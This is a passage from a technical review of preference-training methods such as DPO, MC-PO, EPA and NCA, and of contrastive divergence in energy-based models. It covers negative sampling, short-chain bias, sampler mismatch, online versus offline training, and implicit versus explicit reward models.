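Training only on near-copies ruined the model, an extreme case of the harm from similar pairs described in the previous section. Without near-copies among the candidates, DPO scored 33.7 and 60.3 percent, and MC-PO scored 35.8 and 63.8 percent, so the near-copies hurt both methods, but MC-PO less.

Chen and colleagues attribute MC-PO's greater robustness to its kernel, which they say favors candidates that are hard because of their meaning over those that merely share most of their tokens with the chosen response. It is not obvious why it would. Swapping two tokens makes a text improbable under both the policy and the reference model, and the implicit reward depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. When training raises the chosen response's implicit reward, the near-copy's should tend to rise with it. Counting how often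 the kernel selected near-copies would show whether it avoided them or whether MC-PO was more robust for some other reason.

### Adding negatives that are obviously wrong

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a different problem in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*. DPO is supposed to recover the optimal RLHF policy, but it can do so only if the implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry fit guarantees this equality only if the fit has a unique optimum.

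Suppose judges compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs. Adding 1 to the rewards of C and D changes none of the predicted choices, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds of C and D relative to A and B by about 22,000. Statisticians have long known that the fit to a finite set of items is unique exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. But a prompt has infinitely many possible responses, and Hong and colleagues show that the fit is not unique if even one response never appears in a comparison.

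They replace the paired comparison with an EBM over all possible responses, p(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), which they interpret as the probability that people would rate y the best of all. Its maximum likelihood solution is unique and has the required form. To approximate it, their method, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), minimizes

−log [ exp(s(y_w)) / (exp(s(y_w)) + exp(s(y_l)) + Σ_j exp(s(y_j))) ].

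The responses y_j are weak negatives. They are answers to other prompts in the same batch, so obtaining them takes no extra work, and nearly all of them are bad answers to the current prompt. The ordinary rejected response y_l is a strong negative because it resembles the chosen response. Without the weak negatives, the loss is the DPO loss.

The weak negatives address a problem that Hong and colleagues observed in DPO. After DPO training, answers to the wrong prompt had implicit rewards not much lower than those of ordinary rejected responses, although they should have been far lower. In EPA, the weak negatives lose influence once the model has learned to give them much lower implicit rewards. Suppose the chosen response has an implicit reward of 1, and the rejected response and four weak negatives all have 0. The weak negatives then receive four fifths of the total downward push. If their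 implicit rewards fall to −3, their share drops to about one sixth, and the rejected response receives the rest.

EPA consistently outperformed DPO on open benchmarks. It also outperformed infoNCA, which has a similar contrastive loss and which Hong and colleagues describe as EPA with a component removed. These results are consistent with the poor results of MC-PO's Min variant, because Min replaces a hard negative with an easy one, while EPA keeps the hard one and adds easy ones. Both fit the advice from NCE that noise should resemble the data but also cover the places where the model might go wrong.

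The uniqueness theorem supports EPA less than it appears to, because it concerns the exact likelihood over all responses, which EPA approaches only as the number of negatives grows without limit. With a few negatives per prompt, many responses remain unconstrained. The Bradley-Terry fit would in principle be unique too, given unlimited comparisons and a sampler that could produce every response. In practice, EPA's advantage is that its comparisons cover more kinds of responses.

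### Noise contrastive alignment and the chosen response

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which dates from 2024, brings the binary version of NCE to preference data. In the form that Chen and colleagues tested, its loss is

−log σ(s(y_w)) − ½ · log σ(−s(y_w)) − ½ · log σ(−s(y_l)).

Unlike DPO, NCA constrains each implicit reward separately. The first term raises the chosen response's implicit reward and the second lowers it. Alone, these two terms balance at σ(s(y_w)) = 2/3, where the implicit reward is log 2. This positive target should counteract the fall in the chosen response's probability that often accompanies DPO.

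In Chen and colleagues' experiments, NCA nevertheless scored below DPO in all six comparisons, by between 2 and 13 points. They tuned the learning rate separately but used the same β of 0.01 for every method that has this parameter, a value that may not suit NCA. Still, the results show that a loss can be derived from NCE and protect the chosen response, yet produce a worse model.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result and that the quality of the rejected ones has a limited effect. In NCE terms, better chosen responses change the data the model fits, while better rejected ones only help it fit the same data more accurately. The gains from MC-PO are compatible with this conclusion. Both methods used the same chosen responses, so the gains came from the rejected ones, and they were less than four points except on the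 unstable Mistral runs.

### Why hard negatives might help

Chen and colleagues attribute MC-PO's success to a more accurate estimate of the gradient of log Z. The failure of Min is consistent with this explanation, and so is MC-PO's improvement on Arena-Hard from 63.8 to 66.2 percent when it used three rejected responses per prompt instead of one.

Their results with random selection are harder to reconcile with this explanation. A loss with three random rejected responses weights each by exp(s), as the theory requires, so it estimates the gradient better than a loss with one. But the win rate rose only from 60.3 to 61.2 percent on Arena-Hard and from 33.7 to 34.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, differences well within the variation between runs. If a poor estimate of log Z were DPO's main limitation, the extra responses should have helped more.

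Hard negatives could also help because they produce larger gradients, as Chen and colleagues point out. Under this explanation, which doesn't involve the partition function, Max should work better than proportional sampling. Hard negatives may also weaken the squeezing effect described in the previous section. Picking negatives that the policy has made more likely may do less damage, even if it doesn't make any estimate more accurate. Finally, a hard negative often has the same style and length as the chosen response, so the main difference left to learn from is content.

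A sharper test would independently vary the rejected response's implicit reward under the current policy and its similarity to the chosen response, measured for instance by the CHES score. The prompts, chosen responses and number of pairs would stay fixed. Reward and similarity tend to go together, but near-copies show that they can have opposite effects. Rescaling the loss to give all groups the same average gradient size would remove the advantage of larger steps.

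The test should also include a group whose rejected responses are hard for a policy other than the one being trained. Chen and colleagues' theory requires negatives that match the model being trained, so these negatives should help less even if they are equally difficult by every other measure. On prompts with only a few hundred possible answers, a researcher could compute Z exactly and check whether the method with the most accurate gradient also trains the best model.

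## Bias from chains that stop too early

Even well-chosen negative samples give a wrong gradient if they don't come from the model's distribution. Contrastive divergence (CD) has this error by design, because it stops its chains after a few steps, long before they reach that distribution. The error is small in some models and serious in others.

### The objective and its missing term

Maximum likelihood minimizes KL(p_0 ‖ p_θ), where p_0 is the distribution of the data. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, subtracts a second divergence. If p_k is the distribution of a chain k steps after it starts at the data, the new objective is

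CD_k = KL(p_0 ‖ p_θ) − KL(p_k ‖ p_θ).

No step of a valid chain can take its distribution further from p_θ, so CD_k is never negative. If the chain can move from any output to any other, CD_k is zero only when the model fits perfectly. The subtraction is useful because log Z_θ appears in both divergences and cancels, much as it does in DPO. The direction of steepest descent is

−𝔼_{y∼p_0}[∇E_θ(y)] + 𝔼_{y∼p_k}[∇E_θ(y)] + R_k.

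The first two terms are the usual CD-k update. The third, R_k, arises because changing θ also changes how the chain moves, and therefore p_k. It is the gradient of KL(p_k ‖ p_θ) through p_k, with p_θ held fixed. Since the objective subtracts this divergence, R_k moves the chain's distribution away from the model's. Computing R_k requires differentiating the probabilities of all the paths the chain could take, so CD-k leaves it out.

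Hinton tested the effect of this omission on Boltzmann machines small enough for exact calculation. In 100,000 networks with random weights and random data, a single CD-1 update almost always lowered CD_1. The update reduced the log-likelihood of the data in only 2 of 1,000 such networks. The omitted term was usually small, and it nearly always added to the improvement because p_1 tends to lie between the data and the model. When an update moves the model toward the data, p_1 moves in the same direction, away from the model's previous distribution.

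Short chains also reduce noise. Samples from the model's full distribution vary widely, which can hide the gradient. A sample one step from a training example resembles that example, so most of the variation disappears when training subtracts one from the other. Hinton compares this to a clinical trial with matched patients.

However, a low CD_k does not guarantee a good model. In the three-state example, KL(p_0 ‖ p_θ) is 0.693, but CD_1 is only 0.008 because the chain hardly moves. Hinton warned that slow chains could make the objective small and recommended weight decay to keep them moving.

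### The size of the bias in small models

*On Contrastive Divergence Learning* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton, 2005) compares the solutions of CD-1 with those of maximum likelihood. It uses exact averages throughout, so sampling noise does not affect the comparison.

Their simplest model has two on-off units and one parameter w. The energy is −w if both units are on and 0 otherwise. Suppose both units are on in half the data and only the second is on in the other half. Maximum likelihood gives w = log 3 ≈ 1.10, and the model then has both units on with the correct probability of 0.5. A CD-1 chain starts from the data and updates the first unit, then the second. The second unit starts on, so the first turns on with probability σ(w). If it does, the second stays on with the same probability. Training therefore stops when σ(w)² = 0.5, which gives w ≈ 0.88, and the model has both units on with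 a probability of only 0.446.

The bias makes the fit only slightly worse here. The KL divergence from data to model is 0.549 for maximum likelihood and 0.555 for CD-1. Both are large because the model cannot distinguish "only the first unit on" from "only the second unit on". If the model could reproduce the data exactly, the two methods would agree, because the chain would leave the data distribution unchanged at the right parameters.

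Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton show that CD-1 is biased in this model for almost every data distribution. But across 10,000 random distributions, the divergence between the CD-1 and maximum likelihood solutions was almost always less than 5 percent of the error that remained under maximum likelihood. The bias was largest when a few states held nearly all the probability, as is typical of real data.

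In a model with six visible and four hidden units, maximum likelihood training converged to 27 different solutions and CD-1 to 28. Most of these formed close pairs, with one solution from each method, and the starting weights affected the fit much more than the choice of method.

The remaining bias was also easy to remove. On small patches of handwritten digits, they ran 10,000 iterations of CD-1 followed by 1,000 of exact maximum likelihood, and reached about the same error as with 10,000 exact iterations. This takes 15 percent of the computation if, as they assumed, an exact iteration takes 20 times as much computation as a CD iteration. But these models have so few states that a single step reaches much of the space, so the results are weak evidence about models with distant modes.

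### Updates that can cycle

CD-k without R_k may not minimize anything, so it is not quite an approximate way of minimizing CD_k. Tieleman (2007), in *Some investigations into energy-based models*, showed that its update is not the gradient of any function. In a gradient, the effect of parameter a on the update to parameter b must equal the effect of b on the update to a. An update that changes a in proportion to −b, and b in proportion to a, breaks this condition. The two parameters then circle the origin, and no function of them can decrease all the way around, because it would have to return to its starting point with a lower value.

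Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, proved the same result for CD-1 in restricted (two-layer) Boltzmann machines. They also constructed a regularization function, an extra penalty on the parameters, that makes training cycle forever. They call this function counterintuitive, so the example doesn't suggest that cycling is common, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton's runs all appeared to converge. Yuille (2004), in *The Convergence of Contrastive Divergences*, gave conditions that guarantee convergence to the optimal solution, but these conditions are hard to check in practice.

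### A bound that grows with the weights

How wrong can a single update be? Fischer and Igel, in *Bounding the bias of contrastive divergence learning*, answered this in 2011 for restricted Boltzmann machines. For a model with N units in total, the bias in any one component of the gradient is at most

d · (1 − exp(−N · Δ))^k.

Here d is the total variation distance between the data and model distributions, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Δ is an upper bound on how much the energy can change when a single unit flips, and it increases with the size of the weights.

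With four units and Δ = 0.5, the factor multiplying d is 0.86 after one step and 0.23 after ten. With twenty units and Δ = 1, the bound takes about 340 million steps to halve. The actual bias can be far smaller than the bound, so developers cannot use it to decide how long to run the chains. The bound does show two opposing effects of training. As the model gets closer to the data, d shrinks and the bias tends to shrink with it. But training also tends to enlarge the weights, which makes the chains converge more slowly.

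### Restoring the missing term, with the wrong sign

Hinton's simulations used tiny networks, and the omitted term could matter more in large ones. Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, therefore added an estimate of it to the training of deep image models. With q for the distribution of the chain's end points and H(q) for its entropy, their additional loss is

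𝔼_{y∼q}[E_θ(y)] − H(q).

"Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Models" reduces the first part of the additional loss by differentiating through the last step of Langevin sampling. To raise the entropy, it measures the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbour among 100 earlier samples and rewards larger distances. The gradient of the additional loss was not negligible at any point in training.

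The additional loss prevented the instability seen in earlier models and allowed longer training. On small photographs, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, fell from 53.8 to 32.7 with the first part of the loss and to 25.1 with both. With 60 sampling steps per update, the additional loss increased training computation by about 20 percent.

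But Du and colleagues did not restore R_k. The course project report *Clarifying MCMC-based training of modern EBMs* (Gagnon and Lajoie, 2022) points out that the additional loss has the wrong sign. Hinton's formula confirms this, because R_k increases the divergence between chain and model, whereas the loss Du and colleagues added reduces it. Their chains also start from a buffer of earlier samples and random noise instead of the data, so the method is closer to maximum likelihood than to CD.

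This explains why the wrong sign helped. Maximum likelihood needs samples that match the model, and minimizing the additional loss makes the sampler match it better. This minimization is the inner step of the game between energy and sampler that Dai and Du describe. Here, however, the sampler has no parameters of its own, so training changes the energy to make it easier to sample from.

Gagnon and Lajoie also trained a model of handwritten digits with chains that started at the data. A chain that began at a real digit stayed there, but chains that began at random noise never reached a plausible image. Adding the term with the correct sign did not help, but they tried few settings, so this is weak evidence against it. Du and colleagues' results are evidence for better samples, but they do not show that Hinton was wrong to drop R_k.

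### Which sample came first?

CD is also an adversarial game, and writing out the game links CD directly to DPO. Start at a training example y, run the chain to a new output y′, and show the two to a classifier that must decide which came first. Let p_old be the current model and k(y′|y) the chain's probability of moving from y to y′. The classifier assumes that the data follow p_θ, so its odds for the correct order are

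[p_θ(y) · k(y′|y)] / [p_θ(y′) · k(y|y′)].

Many chains satisfy detailed balance, which means that p_old(y) · k(y′|y) = p_old(y′) · k(y|y′). Substituting this for the ratio of the two k's turns the classifier's loss into

−log σ(log(p_θ(y)/p_old(y)) − log(p_θ(y′)/p_old(y′))).

This is the DPO loss with β = 1, where the training example is the chosen response, the end of the chain is the rejected response, and the current model is the reference. At θ = θ_old, the classifier gives each response a probability of 1/2 of being the chosen one, so the loss is log 2. The gradient step on this loss is then exactly half the CD update.

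CD thus repeatedly takes the first step of DPO. After each step, the updated model becomes the new reference and generates a new rejected response. Ordinary DPO keeps the reference and rejected responses fixed for thousands of steps, so unlike CD, it has a fixed loss function that training can lower.

### When short chains are nearly optimal

In *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms*, Glaser, Huang and Gretton (2025) prove that CD can estimate parameters almost as well as any method can. With n training examples, its error falls in proportion to 1/√n, the best possible rate, so halving the error takes four times as much data. At the previously proven rate of n^(−1/3), it would take eight times as much. If the chains lengthen slowly as n grows, averaging the parameters over the whole run gives an estimate whose variance is at most four times the theoretical minimum in the limit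 of large n.

The proof assumes that the energy is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes only the weights, so the log-likelihood has a single peak. It also assumes that the data come from a model of this form and that the chains mix at a guaranteed rate. Under these conditions, the bias shrinks as the parameters approach their true values, because chains that start at the data are then already close to equilibrium. CD converges if the pull toward the true parameters is stronger than the bias.

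Each additional step multiplies the bias by α, which is below 1 and measures how slowly the chain mixes. If the bias without any steps could be 100 times as strong as the pull, the theorem requires α^k to be below 0.01, where k is the number of steps. This takes 44 steps if α = 0.9 but about 2,300 if α = 0.998, the value in the three-state example. Separate modes push α toward 1, and neural networks do not satisfy the first condition. The theorem therefore explains why CD worked in small, well-behaved models, but it does not guarantee that CD will work in deep ones.

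### What remains when sampling is exact

A language model samples from its policy without running a chain, so on-policy training has no bias from early stopping. But on-policy training can still have a counterpart to R_k. In online DPO, the current policy generates both responses, so changing the policy changes which pairs the loss averages over. The usual gradient omits this effect because it is computed with the pairs held fixed. Like CD, online DPO therefore need not follow the gradient of any fixed function.

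The ignored effect of the policy on its own samples is easy to estimate for a language model, because the probability of each response is known. Reinforcement learning relies on such estimates, since its update comes entirely from this effect. But adding the effect to online DPO would reward the policy for writing pairs that are easy to rank, which is not the aim. As with R_k, the complete gradient is not necessarily more useful.

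A larger error arises when the responses come from a distribution other than the policy. This can happen even if the policy generated them, because many developers exclude unlikely tokens during sampling. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler excludes the third, which raises the other two probabilities to 0.667 and 0.333. If every response earns a reward of 1 and training uses no baseline, exact sampling leaves the tokens' scores unchanged on average. With the truncated sampler, the scores change in the proportions +0.067, +0.033 and −0.1, so training suppresses the third token although no judge has seen it. Subtracting the average reward stops this drift, but the third token's score then stays the same regardless of the reward the token would have earned.

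Small exclusions compound over a long response. If the sampler removes 1 percent of the policy's probability at each position, the 100-token responses it can still produce account for only 37 percent of the probability the policy assigns to responses of that length. For 1,000-token responses, the share is about 0.004 percent.

The software can also cause a mismatch. Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently. Suppose the log-probability of each token differs by 0.01 between them, with random signs. For a 1,000-token response, the total log-probability would typically differ by 0.01 · √1,000, or about 0.3, which changes the response's probability by a factor of about 1.4. If all the differences had the same sign, the factor would be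 about 22,000.

Such small errors can ruin a training run. In a 2025 experiment by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, the reward collapsed partway through reinforcement learning when they left the mismatch uncorrected. Training remained stable when they made the two programs' outputs identical to the last bit. The same year, Qi and colleagues traced much of the mismatch to bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and found that training was more stable with float16, an older format of the same size. Float16 stores three more bits of precision, so its rounding errors are eight times smaller.

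Importance weighting is another remedy, and it also stabilized training in He and colleagues' experiment. It multiplies each response's contribution by π_θ(y|x)/q(y|x), where q is the distribution that the response came from. This corrects the average exactly if q can produce every response the policy can. The weights can vary enormously for long responses, so developers often cap them and accept some bias. CD cannot use this remedy, because calculating the probability that a chain ends at a given output requires summing over every path the chain could have taken to reach it. Weighting also cannot correct for truncated sampling, because it cannot restore responses that the sampler never produces.

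### Online and offline preference training

Pairs from another model are an extreme case of mismatch, but they do not necessarily bias DPO. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, the policy can represent the right implicit reward, and the comparisons cover all responses, then any source of pairs leads to the same optimum. The source matters when the policy cannot fit the preferences exactly or the comparisons leave out some responses. Similarly, CD was biased in the two-unit model only because the model could not reproduce the data.

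Song and colleagues proved in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that offline methods such as DPO need data covering essentially every response any policy might give, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of responses from policies near the reference model. Their hybrid method keeps DPO's fixed pairs but estimates a KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy. It outperformed DPO, even though the fresh responses had no preference labels. Part of the disadvantage of offline training must therefore come from not checking what the policy currently produces.

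Coverage does not seem to explain everything. Also in 2024, *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, by Tang and colleagues, compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the starting policy and found that online training did better. The gap remained when they trained offline on the responses that an online run had generated, which gave both methods the same coverage. Larger policies and different loss functions did not close it either. The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at generating good ones.

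Later comparisons mostly agree. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues tested DPO and a reinforcement learning method on mathematics and instruction following, and every version that refreshed its responses during training clearly beat offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues, in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found an advantage for online DPO even when the judge was a reward model trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO. The fresh responses added no human judgments, so extra information about people's preferences cannot explain the gain.

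Swamy and colleagues suggest that learning to recognize a good response is often easier than learning to write one. A reward model can then learn more from the comparisons than a policy can, and online training transfers what it learned to the policy. They tested the idea on two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and the advantage of online training disappeared. A biased negative term alone would not predict this result, although short responses also leave fewer gaps in the data.

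Offline data can also do as well as online data in ordinary training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with an instruction-trained model, online DPO did better than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly worse on Arena-Hard. The offline pairs came from the starting model, so they were close to on-policy when training began. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is a stronger case, because the model's own responses caused displacement and those of other models did not. In that experiment, having a clear difference between the two responses in a pair mattered more than which model wrote them.

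### Why "short-chain bias" is the wrong name

As training succeeds, the error in contrastive divergence (CD) tends to shrink, while the error in offline preference training tends to grow. In CD, the chains restart at the data and follow the current model, so the bias falls as the model fits better, as long as the chains keep mixing. Offline preference training often starts with a policy close to the one that wrote the responses. As training moves the policy away from that starting point, the fixed pairs represent its behavior less and less well.

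The names also suggest different remedies. Running a longer chain takes only more computation, because the energy function already defines the distribution the chain should sample from. But a person or a reward model must judge each fresh response, and flawed judgments can mislead training even when the sampling is exact. "Sampler mismatch" is a better name for what the two fields share, since it covers truncated sampling and rounding errors as well as old preference pairs, but it leaves out the part of the advantage of online training that comes from the judge.

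## Models that work only with the sampler they were trained with

A chain that stops too early biases every training step, and over a whole run the energy function adapts to that bias. Training settles once the end points of the chains match the data. If the chains are still far from the model's own distribution at that point, samples drawn with the same initialization and number of steps match the data, but the model's distribution can look quite different.

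### Realistic images from the wrong distribution

In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained image models using Langevin chains that started from random noise and ran for a fixed number of steps, usually 100. They used the end points as negative samples, although in theory the chains should have reached equilibrium first and these had not. After training, another 100 steps from fresh noise still produced realistic faces and bedrooms. On faces, the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, was 23.0, compared with 32.7 for a generative adversarial network and 79.1 for a variational autoencoder, two standard image generators.

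In a companion paper, *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020) ran the chains far past their training length and got garish, oversaturated images with much lower energy than real photographs. They found the same defect in every earlier convolutional EBM they examined. These images are spurious modes, which CD's chains miss because they stay near the data. Chains run for the training length head straight toward these modes but stop partway, at the point where the images look right.

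The 2019 experiments also varied the number of steps, using small photographs and a smaller network. The slope is the average steepness of the energy along a chain.

| Steps in training and use | Fréchet inception distance | Slope | Steps × slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 213.1 | 7.78 | 39 |
| 25 | 92.1 | 1.76 | 44 |
| 50 | 68.3 | 0.97 | 49 |
| 100 | 63.8 | 0.49 | 49 |

The last column roughly measures how far a chain travels. It rises by only about a quarter while the number of steps grows twentyfold, so training makes the energy just steep enough for a chain to get from noise to an image in the steps available. The 2020 paper confirms this for chains with little added noise. Their paths are nearly straight, and training with longer chains only makes the slope gentler and doesn't bring the chains any closer to equilibrium.

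More steps alone are therefore not enough. To keep samples from long runs realistic, Nijkamp and colleagues had to tune the noise in each Langevin step to the scale of the data, switch from Adam to plain gradient descent, and use 500 steps with persistent chains. They estimate that chains starting from noise would have needed about 20,000 steps per update.

In the 2019 paper, Nijkamp and colleagues propose keeping the short-run sampler and discarding the energy. They call the sampler "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" but argue that it is a valid model in its own right. When training converges, the average of ∇E over the short-run samples equals its average over the data. If the energy is a weighted sum of fixed features, the samples therefore match the data's average features, which is a respectable criterion for fitting a statistical model. Unlike an equilibrium chain, the short-run sampler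 produces output that depends on its starting noise. Blending two noise patterns therefore produces a smooth series of faces, and a search over starting noise can reconstruct a given photograph.

But anyone who discards the energy can no longer use it to compare two outputs. An image generator can do without that comparison, but preference training needs it because the energy there is a reward.

### A memory for the number of steps

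In *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021) measured this dependence in a simpler model, the restricted Boltzmann machine. They trained these machines on nine data sets, including handwritten digits, clothing, faces and human genetic variants. For the digits, they used 10,000 images, 500 hidden units and about 200,000 updates. The chains started from random states and ran for k steps, with k between 10 and 10,000.

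The researchers saved each model at many points in training, generated 1,000 samples from random starts, and evaluated them as sampling continued. One test compared the correlations between pixels with those in the data. Another measured whether an image's nearest neighbor was usually real or generated. A third used gzip to compress a mixture of real and generated images, which should compress as well as real images alone if both kinds have the same structure. Late in training, all these measures were best after about as many sampling steps as the model had used in training. A model trained with 10 steps produced its best digits after 10 steps, and one trained with 500 produced them after about 500.

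This memory appears only when k is smaller than the mixing time. Decelle and colleagues estimated the mixing time from how long a chain's successive states stay correlated and, separately, from how long chains with random starts take to agree with chains that start at the data. Both estimates grew during training. With k = 10, the memory appeared after roughly 1,000 updates, and with k = 10,000, after roughly 100,000. A run can therefore start in what they call the equilibrium regime, where chains mix before they stop, and pass into the out-of-equilibrium regime without any change in its settings. On the genetic data, the mixing time eventually exceeded 10,000 steps.

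Where the chains start matters as much as how long they run. The table compares three models of the digits, all trained with ten steps per update.

| Start of the training chains | Generation from random starts | Estimated log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Digits after 10 steps, some digits too common after long runs | Poor |
| Training data (CD-10) | No digits, even after 100,000 steps | High |
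| Previous state (PCD-10) | Digits, but only after very long runs | Very high |

The CD result is the strangest, because the model assigns high probability to real digits, but chains started from noise do not reach them. Using ten times as many steps in training did not help. In a CD-100 model, chains started at a real digit stayed near it for about 3,000 steps and then drifted into states that were not digits. CD's chains stay near the data during training, so training does not create a path from noise to digits. The estimated likelihood may also be too high, because Decelle and colleagues had to estimate the partition function by sampling, and such estimates tend to be too low when the sampling misses a region of high probability.

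The out-of-equilibrium regime saves computation for someone who wants only samples. Training with 50 steps from random starts produced digits as good as those from persistent chains with 1,000 steps. Decelle and colleagues therefore recommend short chains for generating data and long chains, lengthened if necessary during training, for learning the distribution itself. Biologists and physicists who interpret the learned weights as a description of their data need the long chains.

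### Why quality peaks at the training length

In *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023) derive the peak from the equations. After k steps, the distribution of a chain is p_θ plus a correction that depends on the starting distribution and fades as the chain mixes. Training adjusts the parameters until p_θ and the correction together reproduce the data. If sampling continues past k steps, the correction fades and the samples match the data less well.

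Their simplest model has the energy J·x²/2, which gives a normal distribution with variance 1/J. If Langevin dynamics starts with variance v, then after a sampling time k the variance is

v · exp(−2Jk) + (1 − exp(−2Jk))/J.

Suppose the data have variance 1, so the correct J is 1. The chains start from noise with variance 4 and run for time 0.5. Setting the formula equal to 1 gives J ≈ 1.96, almost twice the correct value.

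| Sampling time | Variance of the samples |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.82 |
| 0.5, as in training | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 0.51 |

The energy is too steep because it must pull wide noise inward in the short training time of 0.5, and it keeps pulling if the chain runs longer. The starting point also matters, since a chain that starts at the data, with variance 1, ends with variance 0.58 after the same training time.

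Starting noise narrower than the data causes a different problem. With a flat energy, the Langevin noise alone adds 2k to the variance of the samples. If that isn't enough to match the variance of the data, J must become negative to push the samples outward, and a negative J does not define a distribution. Agoritsas and colleagues prove that training diverges in this case.

Their general theorem covers any EBM whose chains satisfy detailed balance and can reach every state. If the training gradient reaches zero, the model reproduces the data's averages of ∇E when the sampler uses the same update rule, starting distribution and number of steps as in training. The theorem's claim that no other procedure reproduces them is slightly too strong. In the example above, a chain that starts with variance 1.82 and runs for 0.25 also ends with variance 1, because it follows the second half of the training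 path. A different procedure can match by coincidence, but training does not ensure this. The theorem also does not cover features of the data that do not appear in ∇E.

Before training has converged, the best sampling time differs from k, the number of sampling steps used in training, and moves toward it. Agoritsas and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network trained with 150 steps, whose best images came after 150 steps, and in a Boltzmann machine with 49 units and k = 5. They generated the Boltzmann machine's training data from known connection strengths, so they could check the energy as well as the samples. With k = 1, the samples were as good as with k = 50, but the connection strengths were badly wrong, so good samples do not show that the energy is good.

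### Policies that write better than they rank

A language model produces exact samples one token at a time, so it has no chain length k to depend on. It could still depend on how responses were generated during training, or write well even if its energy function is poor. Two findings about preference-trained models resemble what happens in the out-of-equilibrium regime. No study has tested whether either finding has the same cause, so the link to short chains is conjecture.

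A DPO policy and its implicit reward use the same probabilities, so a policy that writes good responses might also rank them correctly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score. They trained both kinds on the same preference data, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same source and on pairs from five other sources. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly after training on one set of human-labelled conversations.

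| Model | Same source, implicit | Same source, explicit | Other sources, implicit | Other sources, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |

Across all the training sets, the explicit model won about half of the comparisons when the test data came from the same source as the training data, and more than 90 percent when it came from other sources. On other sources, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and 7 at most. In one exception, after training on a set of chatbot conversations, Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored 60.1 percent on RewardBench and the explicit model scored 56.3.

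DPO nevertheless improved the policy's writing, raising Gemma-2B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.9 to 10.1 percent. Lin and colleagues then ran two more rounds of DPO on fresh responses, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst of every eight. The win rate reached 13.9 percent with the explicit reward and 11.1 percent with the implicit one. The policy therefore improved a little more by training on its own rankings, even though its implicit reward ranked responses less well than the explicit one. The gap between sample quality and scoring quality is much smaller here than in the image models, where the short-run samples were good but the energy put most of its probability on garish pictures.

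Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model computes ⟨u, h⟩, where h is the hidden representation of the entire prompt and response and u is a trained vector. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose both models are trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" on some prompts, and only the last layer of each changes. In the explicit model, training adjusts u, which changes the score of every response. If "Sure" has a representation like that of "Yes", and "Never" one like that of "No", the explicit model also learns to prefer "Sure" to "Never". In the language model, training adjusts only the vectors for "Yes" and "No", because the updates to all other tokens' vectors cancel, so its ranking of "Sure" and "Never" does not change. Razin and colleagues prove a result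 of this kind for tokens that never appear in training.

In real models, training changes all the layers, but the dependence on wording persists. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, and usually on ordinary test responses too. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, subjects far from the training data.

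That pattern is evidence against a shared cause. An energy function trained with short chains is reliable along the paths the chains take and unreliable elsewhere, so if DPO had the same problem, its reward should be most accurate on familiar responses and least accurate on unfamiliar subjects. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to how the model computes the reward, which would matter even with a perfect sampler.

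In an experiment that shows the opposite split, they trained a model with a billion parameters to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit each point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit model, but the policy could not write a single correct cycle. This is possible because the implicit reward measures a change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes a correct cycle with probability 10^−20. At β = 0.1, training can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of 1 by making a correct cycle about 22,000 times as likely, which raises its probability to only about 2 · 10^−16.

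The result resembles that of the model trained with CD-10, which assigned high probability to digits but could not produce them. Tang and colleagues' offline policies, which were better at telling responses apart than at writing good ones, are a milder case. But the causes differ, because the CD-10 model's digits are probable and hard to reach by sampling, whereas the correct cycles remain improbable and an exact sampler rightly fails to produce them.

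### Safety training and the opening words

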